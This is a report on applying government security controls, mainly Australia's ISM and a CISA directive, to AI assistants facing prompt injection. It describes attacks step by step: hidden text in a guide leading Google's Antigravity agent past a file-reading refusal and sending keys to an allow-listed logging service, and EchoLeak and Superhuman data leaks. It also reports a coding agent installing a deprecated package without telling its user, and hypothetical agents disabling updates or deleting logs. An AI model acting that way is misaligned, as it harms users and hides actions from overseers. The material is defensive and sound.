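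In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to federal civilian agencies on 10 June. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) sets out the four factors that agencies must assess:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the public
- whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw
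- whether an attacker can automate the exploitation
- whether success gives the attacker partial or total control

When a flaw is in the worst category on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already used it. Agencies must meet these deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal use, has set the same date for cloud providers, including those that host assistants, to adopt matching rules.

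The directive is less demanding than its three-day deadline suggests. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1 percent of flaws had to be fixed that quickly and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Even so, Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. His doubt has some support, since organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws on that list in 2025, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days.

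Fast patching is worthwhile for an assistant's ordinary layers, but it does very little against prompt injection. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. CISA's test of public exposure also suits assistants poorly, because an internal assistant may have no internet address yet still read text from strangers every time it searches a mailbox. EchoLeak would not have qualified for the three-day category anyway, since Microsoft knew of nobody exploiting it.

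The Australian Signals Directorate recommends reducing the risk of bad updates by choosing suppliers that test their patches and provide them separately from optional new features. An agency can then install the patches automatically and hold back the features for testing. This works for a connector or an operating system but is much harder for a model, because retraining it to resist injections can also change how it summarises letters and when it calls tools.

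Some agencies will be tempted to have an agent do the patching. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. An organisation gives a patching agent broad permission to change files. A malicious insider from outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The guidance also warns that an agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

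### When the vendor changes the model

An agency normally installs software updates itself, so it can test or postpone them. With a hosted model, the vendor can replace the model, rewrite its own part of the system prompt or adjust the filters without any action by the agency. The product name and text box that staff see stay the same.

Any of these changes can weaken a defence. A new model that follows users' instructions more faithfully may also follow an attacker's more faithfully. If a vendor loosens a filter because it blocks too much legitimate mail, more injections will also get through. If the interface starts to display images from the web, attackers gain a new way to extract data, which tests run before the change could not have found.

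Some vendors offer version pinning, which lets the customer keep a particular dated version of a model until the customer chooses another or the vendor retires it. Pinning is most common where agencies build their own assistants through a programming interface, as some do with GovAI. A finished product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot gives the customer much less control. Even when a model is pinned, the vendor may keep changing the filters applied to it. An agency that stays on an old version for too long also misses improvements in resistance to injection, so pinning is best used to gain time to test the replacement.

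Agencies can pin the surrounding software more reliably. ISM-2154, a new control in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), recommends that developers pin their software's external components to approved versions. The manual (ISM) is the directorate's catalogue of numbered security controls for government systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* likewise recommends limiting agents to an approved list of tools and tool versions, and checking regularly that these are still secure. An agency should also keep a copy of each tool's description and compare it with the new one after every update.

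The agency needs notice of changes it cannot block. Its contract can require the vendor to announce changes to the model, filters, tools and standing instructions, and to give the date when an old version will be withdrawn. Urgent repairs cannot wait for a notice period, but the vendor can report them promptly. AWS published its bulletin on Amazon Q and Kiro on 7 October 2025, almost twelve weeks after the first update it describes. A vendor may have good reason to withhold the details of an attack while customers update, but it could announce much sooner that the software now behaves differently.

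A notice is of little use to an agency that does not know what it is running. The September changes to the ISM recommend a register of AI agents, with each agent's identifier, owner, purpose, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and data sources (ISM-2134 and ISM-2135). That list omits the model version, which an agency should add, along with the versions of the system prompt, filters, connectors and tool descriptions, and the date of each change. Without those dates, investigators who find a false summary from March may be unable to tell which model produced it.

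The ISM also recommends security testing before a system goes into service, before significant changes and at least every six months, where it previously required only an annual test (ISM-2118). If a vendor changes a hosted model without notice, the agency cannot test the change beforehand. It can detect such changes sooner by running a small, fixed set of injection tests about once a week and investigating when the results shift. The agency should run the full set of tests when a vendor announces a change and when it makes any change of its own, including rewording the system prompt. Each test should be repeated many times because the same input can produce different outputs.

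### What backups and rollback restore

Backups apply to assistants more directly than patching does. If an injected instruction leads an agent to delete a folder or overwrite a payment record, the agency can restore it from a backup. The agency should also back up the assistant's system prompt, settings, tool permissions, stored memory and search index, which a backup plan written for office files may leave out.

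The agent must not be able to reach the backups. The Amazon Q prompt targeted cloud resources as well as files, and an agent with administrator rights over a cloud account could delete any backups stored there. Among the ISM's new controls, ISM-2151 recommends storing backups in a form that nobody can alter or delete until their retention period ends, and ISM-2152 recommends keeping the backup system apart from the working systems, with a separate login for its administrators.

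Restoring an assistant's search index or memory takes more care than restoring a file. If an outsider's email has planted a false note in the memory, the agency can go back to a copy from before the email arrived, if it can establish when that was. It has to remove the email from the mailbox first, because otherwise the assistant may retrieve it and save the note again, and a rebuilt search index will include the email again. If the note is older than the oldest backup, every backup contains it, and the safest course is to erase the memory and start again.

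Rollback means returning software or settings to an earlier version. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends it for agents that begin to behave unpredictably. Rollback can correct a bad system prompt or a faulty extension, but it can also undo a fix. For example, a customer who returned to an Amazon Q language server from before 17 July 2025 would lose the confirmation step added that day. Customers can roll back a hosted model only if the vendor still offers the old version.

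Restoring a backup does not make disclosed data secret again. The agency can replace a leaked password, and the ISM recommends changing or revoking an application's fixed credentials after a suspected compromise (ISM-2144), but the agency cannot replace a claimant's medical history or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

Restoring a backup also cannot undo decisions. If an attacker has changed a claimant's bank details, restoring the record corrects the next payment, but the agency must still try to recover the last one from the bank. In the benefits-letter example, there may be nothing to restore. The assistant reported that the payslips had arrived and the caseworker approved the claim, but no file was changed. To correct this, the agency has to find and reopen the claims that staff decided based on such summaries.

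## Application control, macro restrictions and hardening

Patching fixes flaws in approved software. Application control blocks any software that is not on the agency's approved list, unlike antivirus programs, which block only what they recognise as harmful. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts three ways of identifying a file on the list.

| Rule | What the computer checks | How it can fail |
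|---|---|---|
| Hash | A fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file | Every update needs a new entry, so administrators can fall behind |
| Publisher | The digital signature of the company that made the file, together with the product's name | A bad update passes if the company has signed it |
| Path | The folder that contains the file | Anyone who can write to the folder can add a program |

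CERT NZ's *Enable application control*, a New Zealand government guide, ranks hash rules as the strongest type of rule. The Australian Signals Directorate rejects rules based on file names because an attacker can rename malware.

The computer makes these checks when a program or script is about to run. In the benefits-letter example, the caseworker's browser and PDF viewer have already passed them by the time the model reads the white paragraph. The paragraph is not a program, so it has no hash or publisher to check. The approved assistant does the harm with functions it already has, without starting a new program. If the agency rents the assistant as a cloud service, the model does not run on a computer where the agency's rules apply.

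Intruders have long exploited the same gap by misusing legitimate programs already on a computer, a technique called "living off the land". In the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), the center's TJ Sayers describes AI tools as the newest front for this technique. The usual remedy is to block the programs that attackers misuse most. An agency can block PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, for caseworkers who don't need it, but blocking their AI assistant would defeat the purpose of providing it.

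Two ISM controls recommend preventing unprivileged users from running script engines such as PowerShell (ISM-1491) and from installing unapproved applications (ISM-1592). In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate changed "users" to "human users" in both, so, read literally, they no longer cover an agent that has its own account. The ISM restricts agents separately, but an agency should still apply these two controls to them, because an agent that handles benefit claims, like a caseworker, doesn't need PowerShell.

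### Allow lists for tools

Application control is much more useful when an agency applies it to the assistant's tools. The software around the model can keep a list of approved tools and refuse calls to any others. An assistant that only summarises letters does not need an email tool, and without one it cannot send an email even if a letter contains instructions to do so. ISM-2156 recommends limiting agents to the minimum set of tools, functions and permissions needed for their purpose. An approved tool's privileges determine what it may do once the model calls it.

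Many assistants connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The programs that offer these tools, called MCP servers, may run on the user's computer or the publisher's. An allow list should specify each server's publisher and version, but some of the code that runs can still change even when the version is pinned.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation in the lab of the security company Corelight that was set to run one exact release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, that release ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages, because the program that launched it downloaded them again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handled cryptography. In one week, MCP servers on that workstation connected over 1,600 times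 to the lab's management systems. There were 11 of these, and one was the firewall, so a malicious package would have had valuable access.

Corelight then froze five servers. It installed each one once, from a list containing the hash of every package, and started that copy directly from then on. Over the next two weeks the five servers started 457 times, always with the same packages. This applies the hash rule to tools, and it has the same drawback. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day, including some that were important for security. Somebody has to keep checking frozen packages for flaws and approving replacements.

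Agents should not be able to add tools to the list themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on Glow Labs research into sessions where coding agents installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98 percent of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. One agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

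One of the abandoned servers, which lets an agent operate a browser, has a flaw that allows an injection to run any command on the computer. Its maintainers do not plan to fix the flaw. As of early November 2026, there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to raise an alarm, because a trusted program is installing a public package and no new application appears in the software inventory.

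### Malicious and altered tools

On 29 October 2026, malicious versions of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that up to 5,000 users may have been affected. The malicious versions collected information about developers' computers and tried to install a backdoor, which would have given the attacker lasting remote access.

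Application control might have blocked the backdoor if it was a separate program, but the extension ran inside an editor that developers were allowed to use. ISM-1235 recommends restricting extensions to an approved set. If that set listed extensions only by name, the malicious versions would have passed, because they had the name of a well-known product. An agency that approved specific versions and waited a day or two before accepting new ones would have avoided them.

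The Claude Code extension contained malicious code, but a tool can also do harm through its description alone. Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injections or poisoned tools, and 16 percent ran code during installation or loading. For suspicious agent skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks), the figures were 26 percent and zero. These are shares of the suspicious components only, so they do not measure how common such components are.

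Ox's other findings show why the conventional rules are hard to apply to tools. A publisher rule requires a known publisher, but Ox could identify the source owner of only 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. A hash rule requires a file to check, but 67 percent of the servers ran on their publisher's own infrastructure. Comparing each version with the previous one can reveal tampering, but 82 percent of the malicious ones were already malicious in the first version Ox observed.

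Ox sells security software, so it has a reason to emphasise these gaps. Even if its percentages are inexact, an agency should refuse tools from publishers it cannot identify and, where possible, run MCP servers on its own infrastructure from reviewed code.

If an agency must use a remote server, it can keep a hash of each tool's description and block the tool if the description changes. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a daily check that uses hashes to detect changed tools, searches their descriptions for suspicious wording and sends an alert when it finds either. It caught all 20 poisoned tools in their test and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that the check would accept a tool that was already poisoned when they first approved it, and Ox's figures suggest that poisoned tools usually are. The remote code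 can also change while its description stays the same.

### Outside applications and unapproved assistants

An outside application can reach an agency's data without being installed on the agency's computers. For example, a note-taking service might ask a caseworker for permission to read their mailbox. The caseworker can grant it with one click through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account on another service without knowing the password. The service then reads the mail from its own servers, so application control has no program to check. Multi-factor authentication does not help either, because the caseworker has logged in properly and approved the access.

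ISM-2137 recommends that only authorised administrators be able to give this consent. ISM-2138 recommends reviewing existing consents at least every six months. The review is necessary because preventing staff from giving new consents may leave the old ones in force. ISM-2139 recommends logging when applications receive and use access.

Unapproved assistants are harder to keep out because staff can use many of them on an ordinary web page. The Australian Signals Directorate does not count web filtering as application control, but filtering is the more relevant measure for a chatbot in a browser. In February 2025 the Australian government directed federal entities to block access to products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to remove existing installations, according to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025). A ban on one supplier does not stop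 staff from using other unapproved chatbots that nobody has noticed yet.

The Australian Office of Financial Management, which manages the federal government's debt, takes the opposite approach. Staff may use only approved AI tools within the Treasury's computer systems, according to a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics. This is closer to application control because new products are forbidden until approved. To enforce such a rule technically, an agency would have to block AI sites as a category and make exceptions for the approved ones. Even then, a caseworker could photograph a letter with a personal phone and upload it. That is a good reason to provide an approved assistant that staff can use for their work.

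AI browser extensions need particular attention because they run inside an approved browser and may have permission to read every page the user opens, including claimants' records in the agency's case system. Browsers let administrators enforce the approved set of extensions that ISM-1235 recommends, so this is one of the easier gaps to close.

### Model files and code the assistant writes

Opening a model's files can be dangerous for an agency that runs its own model, because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain commands that run when software loads the file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) recommends storing models in formats that cannot run code (ISM-2072) and verifying their source and integrity (ISM-2086). An agency can verify a model by comparing a file's hash with the one the developer has published.

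These checks can stop a malicious file and show whether anyone has altered the model since its developer published it. They do not protect against instructions hidden in white text in a claimant's letter, because a genuine model from a reputable developer is also vulnerable to prompt injection. An agency that uses a hosted model never handles the model files, so it has to ask the vendor about these checks.

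Application control is harder to apply to code that the assistant writes itself. A new script cannot already be on an approved list, but the assistant may have a good reason to run one, such as adding up the earnings on a claimant's payslips. If the agency approves the interpreter, the program that runs scripts, it may in effect approve any script the model writes. The Center for Internet Security recommends human approval before AI tools execute code. This is sensible when the user is a programmer, but few caseworkers could tell whether a page of Python was safe.

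A sandbox is an environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. For the payslip calculation, the sandbox should contain the payslips but no passwords or other claimants' files, and it should have no network connection. It should also limit the time and memory the code can use, and delete everything except the result when the code finishes. An injection could still lead the model to write malicious code, but that code could read only the payslips and could not send them anywhere directly. The sandbox would not prevent a false total, which could lead to a wrong decision about the claim.

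The sandbox must cover every program the agent can start. If it covers Python but the agent can also run commands in a terminal outside the sandbox, an injected instruction can direct the agent to use that terminal.

### The comparison with Office macros

Malicious macros are the threat covered by the Essential Eight that most resembles instructions hidden in a letter, because they also arrive inside a document that the recipient has good reason to open. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) recommends blocking macros in files from the internet (ISM-1488) and disabling them for staff with no demonstrated business need (ISM-1671). Most staff lose very little when macros are disabled, because Office keeps a macro separate from the document's text and the caseworker can still read the whole letter.

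Software cannot disable the instructions in a letter before a model reads it, because they are text like the rest of the letter. It could remove invisible text, including the white paragraph, but the claimant could then put the same sentence in black type on the ninth page of an attachment, where someone relying on a summary might never look.

The stricter macro rules do not work well against prompt injection either. ISM-1674 allows only macros that run in a sandbox, are in a trusted folder or are digitally signed by a trusted publisher. A digital signature can prove who sent a letter, but claimants rarely sign letters digitally, and a colleague's signed report may quote an outsider's email.

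ISM-1890 recommends checking macros for malicious code before approving them. A specialist can do this because a macro is written in a programming language whose commands have defined effects. But the effect of a sentence on a language model depends on the model and the rest of the context window, and can vary from one run to the next. According to the manual, validating and sanitising retrieved content, and marking where it begins and ends, can reduce the risk of indirect injection but not eliminate it. ISM-2158 therefore recommends treating such content as untrusted even after these steps.

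Distinguishing internal from external files is still useful. The assistant's software can record that a letter came from outside the agency, and some system designs use this information to restrict the assistant's tools while outside text is in the context window.

The manual's restrictions on Office itself are a better model for assistants than its macro rules. The Office restrictions block it from starting other programs (ISM-1667), creating executable content (ISM-1668) and inserting code into other running programs (ISM-1669), whatever the document contains. An agency can limit an assistant in the same way, by letting the model read the whole document and restricting what the assistant can do afterwards.

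### Closing the exits

Hardening includes turning off functions that staff do not need, which ISM-1470 recommends for all user applications. In an assistant, the most important functions to examine are those that can send data out. These include functions not obviously meant for sending, such as automatic image loading, which EchoLeak used to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Setting | What it prevents | What remains |
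|---|---|---|
| Do not load images from outside sites | Data leaving as soon as an answer appears on the screen | Links that a user might click |
| Show outside links as plain text with the full address | Data leaving through a careless click | A user can still copy the address into a browser |
| Turn off web search and browsing | Data leaving in search terms or page requests, and injections on web pages | Injections in letters, emails and shared files |
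| Limit outbound connections to approved destinations | Direct connections to an attacker's server | Approved destinations that an attacker can read or use as a relay |

The manual recommends disabling direct access to external public data sources for AI applications that process classified data (ISM-2112). Its stated purpose is to prevent leaks, since a web search can reveal part of a classified prompt. The control also keeps out injections on web pages, so it is more valuable than that purpose suggests. It applies to material marked "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" and above, so a chat tool that handles only unclassified material can keep its web search.

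Under these settings, a caseworker who wants to check an employer's address has to open a separate browser, and staff who find this annoying may ask for web search back. An agency can reasonably allow web search in an assistant that has no access to case files and block it in one that does.

For outbound connections, ISM-1416 recommends software firewalls that restrict computers to approved applications and services. This works well for a tool server on the agency's own network, but less well for a cloud assistant, whose requests may come from the vendor's servers, outside the control of the agency's firewall. In the final version of EchoLeak, the browser contacted Microsoft Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, so a firewall at the victim's office could have examined only an ordinary connection to Microsoft. An agency that buys such a product therefore depends on the vendor to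 restrict outbound connections, and should ask about those restrictions before signing a contract.

Network rules also have to check where a request ends up. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, could follow a redirect from one web address to an internal one without properly checking the destination. An attacker could use this flaw, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, to reach services that were closed to the outside world. Google fixed it by adding a list of permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe addresses.

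### When an approved destination leaks data

In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the security company PromptArmor demonstrates how data can escape from Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in AI agents, to a destination on an allow list.

1. A user asked the agent to help connect a program to an Oracle product, and gave it the address of a guide found online.
2. The guide contained hidden instructions in one-point type, which the agent followed.
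3. The agent tried to open a file of passwords and keys. Antigravity's file-reading tool refused, so the agent displayed the contents with an ordinary terminal command.
4. The agent added the stolen data to a web address and directed its browser tool to open it.
5. The address belonged to a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive there. Antigravity's default allow list included this service, so the browser opened the page and the data reached the attacker's log.

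The file restriction failed because it covered only one of the agent's tools. If the operating system had denied the agent access to the file, the terminal command would have failed too. The allow list did work as configured, but it included a request-logging service. Developers use these services to test their own programs, which may be why this one was on the list. However, a request-logging service shows its users whatever other computers send it, so it was a very poor choice for an agent that could read passwords.

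The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a report for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, includes the demonstration among its examples, according to Help Net Security. The demonstration was a test by researchers, with no real victim. It depended on the user having turned on the browser tools and accepted the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, but its account is specific enough for others to check. PromptArmor did not report the problem privately before publishing because Google already warned new users about data theft.

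Removing the logging service from the list would have blocked only one way to steal data from Antigravity. PromptArmor found three others that did not need the browser tools. Willison (2025) quotes another researcher who found that Antigravity could leak data through images and said that Google had classified this as intended behaviour. 0DIN's *Faking the pipeline* describes a similar attack, where instructions hidden in a web page's title led the agent to put a secret key in an image's address.

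An allow list can also fail when every site on it belongs to a reputable company. In January 2026, Willison described a flaw in Superhuman, an email application whose content security policy allowed images from the Google Docs domain. Google Forms is on the same domain and saves data sent in a web address. An attacker could create a form and use an injection to make the application request an "image" whose address contained the victim's data. Google would store the data as a response to the attacker's form. Superhuman treated the flaw as a high priority and fixed it.

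Before approving a destination, an agency needs to know who can read the requests sent there. A site is unsuitable if outsiders can publish forms or read request logs on it, or if it fetches other pages on demand. Parts of Google's and Microsoft's domains fail this test, and most agencies need at least one of the two companies. The agency can approve exact addresses instead of whole domains, and reject any request to which the model has added text. A benefits assistant that summarises letters and searches case files may need no outside site except the vendor's own service, in which case its list of approved web destinations can be empty.

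## Identity, privileges and authentication

An assistant with no way to send data out can still read files and change records. Which ones depends on whose permissions it uses. Some assistants use the permissions of the person asking, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. Others have their own account, which suits agents that run overnight or serve many people. The conventional principle in both cases is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. Staff accounts often have more access than that, and an assistant that uses a staff member's permissions has the same excess access.

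### Borrowed permissions and overshared files

Letting an assistant borrow its user's permissions prevents staff from using it to open anything they could not open themselves. But many people can open far more than they need.

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits-letter example can open 40,000 case files, because colleagues across a region cover for one another. Reading them at one a minute would take about 18 working weeks, so nobody browses them. The assistant can search all of them in seconds. The time it took to look through the files had protected them, though nobody had planned it that way, and the assistant removes that protection without any change in permissions.

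The UK Government suggests limiting the problem of overshared internal files by removing search options. The more common precaution in its Copilot trial was to keep the assistant off the internet, which does not address this problem.

Some agencies use classification labels to restrict who can read a document, but an assistant may not recognise them. IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings* reports that Copilot did not work with Janusseal, a labelling program for Windows. People interviewed for the Australian government's trial feared that staff could access information without permission. Microsoft called this a third-party labelling issue and said Copilot had a built-in fail-safe. Whoever is at fault, an agency that depends on labels has to test whether its assistant follows them.

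An agency can also deny an assistant access to an entire system. When the NDIA, Australia's disability insurance agency, planned its use of Copilot, it gave the assistant no access to its case system, PACE. This limit is crude, but it works even if nobody corrects the permissions inside PACE. Copilot could still process participants' data in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, so the protection depends on how much case material staff save there.

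### An agent with its own account

An agent's own account needs enough access for every user and task it serves, so the agent can usually do more than any one user. This makes it prone to becoming a confused deputy, a program that someone with less access tricks into misusing its own. In their May 2026 guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its four foreign counterparts illustrated the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent.

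1. An organisation wants an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it.
4. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the use of all the agent's privileges.
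5. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

The agent reads vendors' emails, so the attacker might achieve a similar effect by hiding instructions in an invoice, without compromising a tool. The agencies recommend separating agents by function, which here might mean that one agent reads the correspondence and another makes the payments. This helps only if the paying agent's software checks each payment against the contract. Otherwise, the reading agent can pass the injected instructions on to the paying agent.

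*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. Its examples include an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. It also describes how permissions build up because new features request more access and nobody withdraws it when a feature is retired. ISM-2156, the control that limits agents to the minimum tools and permissions, therefore calls for repeated reviews as well as a careful launch.

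The Essential Eight bars the use of privileged accounts, such as administrator accounts, for email or browsing unless they are explicitly authorised to use online services (ISM-1175). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) applies general account controls like this one to AI agents as well as people, so an agent with administrator rights should not be reading the public's letters. But the Information Security Manual defines a privileged account as one that can alter or bypass security controls. An account that can change a claimant's bank details or open 40,000 case files may not meet that definition, in which case the rule would not cover it.

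### Why multi-factor authentication does not help

Multi-factor authentication is complete before the assistant reads anything. The caseworker enters a password and touches a security key. The service then gives the browser a session token, a string of characters sent with later requests so that the caseworker does not have to log in each time. The assistant searches the case files within that session, or with a token derived from it. When the white paragraph in the letter causes a tool call, the call therefore comes from the caseworker's own account and device, after a genuine login.

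Several newer or stricter controls on sessions run into the same difficulty.

| Control | What it does | Why an injection gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-0428 | Locks a session after 15 minutes without activity, or 12 hours in total | The caseworker is active, and the injection needs only seconds |
| ISM-2147 | Ties session tokens to one device, so that a thief cannot use them on another | The assistant uses the token in the session it belongs to |
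| ISM-2136 | Weighs signals such as the device's condition and the user's behaviour | Opening 500 files in a minute might look odd, but opening one extra file would not |

Asking for the second factor again before a sensitive action would not help much. A caseworker who has just given the assistant a task would probably touch the security key, assuming that the request was part of that task. The touch confirms that the caseworker is present, but not that they know what the assistant is about to do.

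Agencies should still require multi-factor authentication for assistants. Someone who logs in with a stolen password can now ask the assistant to find the most sensitive files, instead of spending weeks looking for them.

Checking the source of a request is more useful against injection than checking the session again. ISM-2126, which the Australian Signals Directorate added in September 2026, recommends that staff use a method agreed in advance or a separate trusted channel to confirm a requester's identity before changing bank details or making a payment. If a letter asks for payments to go to a new account, staff can call the number already on file to check whether the claimant wants the change. The control refers to "personnel", so an agency that lets an agent change bank details should build the same check into the payment software.

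### The permission rule in ISM-2157

In December 2025 the manual gained controls recommending fine-grained permissions for AI applications (ISM-2092) and access to sensitive data based on roles (ISM-2093), according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025). ISM-2157 followed in September 2026 and is more exact. It recommends that an agent's tools obey both the access controls of the user and an authorisation specific to the agent and its task. As a formula:

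effective permissions = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions for this task

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so only permissions in both sets remain. Each permission combines an action with an object, such as reading a particular case file. Even a powerful agent can do no more for a junior member of staff than that person could do alone. When a senior official gives the agent a narrow task, it cannot use all of the official's access.

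In the benefits-letter example, the user's set lets the caseworker read 40,000 files. The agent's task is to summarise one letter and check for payslips, so its set contains only read access to the claimant's file. The intersection is read access to that one file. Even if the model follows an instruction in the letter to collect other people's records, the agent cannot open the other 39,999 files.

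The attacker can still make the assistant report that the payslips have arrived, and can steal the one file if the assistant has a way to send data out. If the claimant wrote the letter, they will already know much of what the file contains, though it might name an informant or mention a fraud inquiry. But a violent former partner could write in the claimant's name and use that one file to find out where the claimant now lives.

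The agency also has to define the task narrowly. If an agent works through 200 letters in a single context window, its permissions for the task cover 200 files, and an instruction in the first letter can affect the other 199 files. The agent should get separate permissions and a fresh context window for each letter.

Limiting the assistant to the files for its current task prevents some useful work. Suppose the caseworker reads the summary and asks whether the claimant's partner has reported the same rent. The assistant cannot open the partner's file because it is outside the task. The software could treat the question as a new task and grant access to that file, but it should first clear the letter from the context window. Otherwise the assistant can follow the letter's hidden instructions while it has access to both files.

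### Dropping to the writer's privileges

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has drawn attention to a stricter rule. David C quotes it from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". The formula gains another term:

effective permissions = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions for this task ∩ the permissions of everyone whose text the model is reading

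Anybody can post a letter in a claimant's name, so the agency has to treat the writer as a stranger, who is not allowed to open any of its files. Once the letter is in the context window, the assistant is not allowed to open them either. It can summarise the letter, but the caseworker has to look for the claimant's payslips.

The table compares the rules, assuming the agency holds 2 million files and an agent with its own account can open them all.

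| Rule | Files within reach | What the letter's writer can still do | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its own account for everyone | 2,000,000 | Falsify the summary, or steal any file in the agency if there is a way out | None |
| The assistant borrows the caseworker's permissions | 40,000 | Falsify the summary, or steal any of those files if there is a way out | Little |
| ISM-2157 | 1 | Falsify the summary, or steal this claimant's file if there is a way out | Questions that involve other files |
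| Privileges drop to the writer's | 0 | Falsify the summary of the letter | The payslip check, and any other work that combines the letter with agency records |

Taken literally, the stricter rule would prevent most of the work agencies buy these assistants to do. A single case file may contain emails from the claimant, an employer and a doctor. An assistant that has read all three could do only what all three writers are allowed to do, which is almost nothing. The rule also forbids some harmless reading. If the assistant reads a letter, then opens the case file and shows the result only to the caseworker, the letter's writer gains no access to the file.

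David C applies the rule to tools, reasoning that a model reading a random outsider's email should not have a privileged tool because nobody would give one to the outsider. Agencies could adopt this narrower version. While an outsider's text is in the context window, the assistant would keep the read access that ISM-2157 allows but lose every tool that sends messages or changes records. The agency would also have to block outside links and images, which EchoLeak used to send data out.

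Neither rule prevents the false summary, because reporting on the letter is the task itself and requires no extra permission.

### Who decides what a task needs

ISM-2157 works only if something other than the model sets the limits of the task. If the model reads the letter and then requests files, the letter can influence which files it requests. In the benefits agency, ordinary software could take the case number from the screen the caseworker has open and give the model access to that file before it reads the letter.

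Least privilege is much easier to apply to an assistant with a few well-defined jobs than to one that accepts any request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that the access an agent needs depends on the task and may change as new subgoals emerge. A fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task will often be too broad for any particular one.

The evidence on letting staff set the limits on what an assistant may do is discouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a controlled study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Policies written by users blocked less overreach than either of the two alternatives in the study, one of which asked users for permission as the agent worked. The policies reduced interruptions but did not reliably save time overall.

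Software could instead learn what each user would allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted users' choices with 94.4 percent accuracy (about one error in 18) when it was highly confident, and 66.9 percent when it had no record of a user's earlier choices. The same research found that users tend to grant agents too much access, so an accurate prediction may reproduce a bad decision. An agency does not need these predictions when it already knows which file a caseworker is working on.

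### Agent identities and registers

To apply the formula, software has to identify both the agent making a request and the user it is acting for. ISM-2133 recommends giving every agent a unique identity, separate from staff accounts. The agent then logs in as itself and presents proof that the caseworker has authorised it. If it used the caseworker's account instead, the case system could not distinguish the two or give the agent less access than the caseworker has. Investigators would also be unable to tell whether the agent or the caseworker had opened a file.

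The register of agents (ISM-2134 and ISM-2135) supports the other half of the formula, but an agency could fill it in by copying down whatever access each agent already has, which would record any excess access without reducing it. Reviewers should check each permission in the register against the agent's stated purpose.

Registers of AI agents go out of date quickly because staff can create agents without going through the IT department. A Cloud Security Alliance survey published in April 2026 found that 82 percent of enterprises had AI agents they had not known about, according to TechInformed. Token Security commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves caution.

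*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the May guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running and refusing access to any unregistered agent or cryptographic key. Refusal matters more, because it stops an unregistered agent from working and gives its owner a reason to come forward.

Agents also need their access removed when their work ends. The manual recommends removing access on the day a user no longer needs it (ISM-0430) and disabling ordinary access after 45 days of inactivity (ISM-1404). The inactivity rule works badly for an agent that runs on a timer, because it never becomes inactive and may keep checking an abandoned mailbox every morning for years. Its owner should have to confirm periodically that somebody still uses the results.

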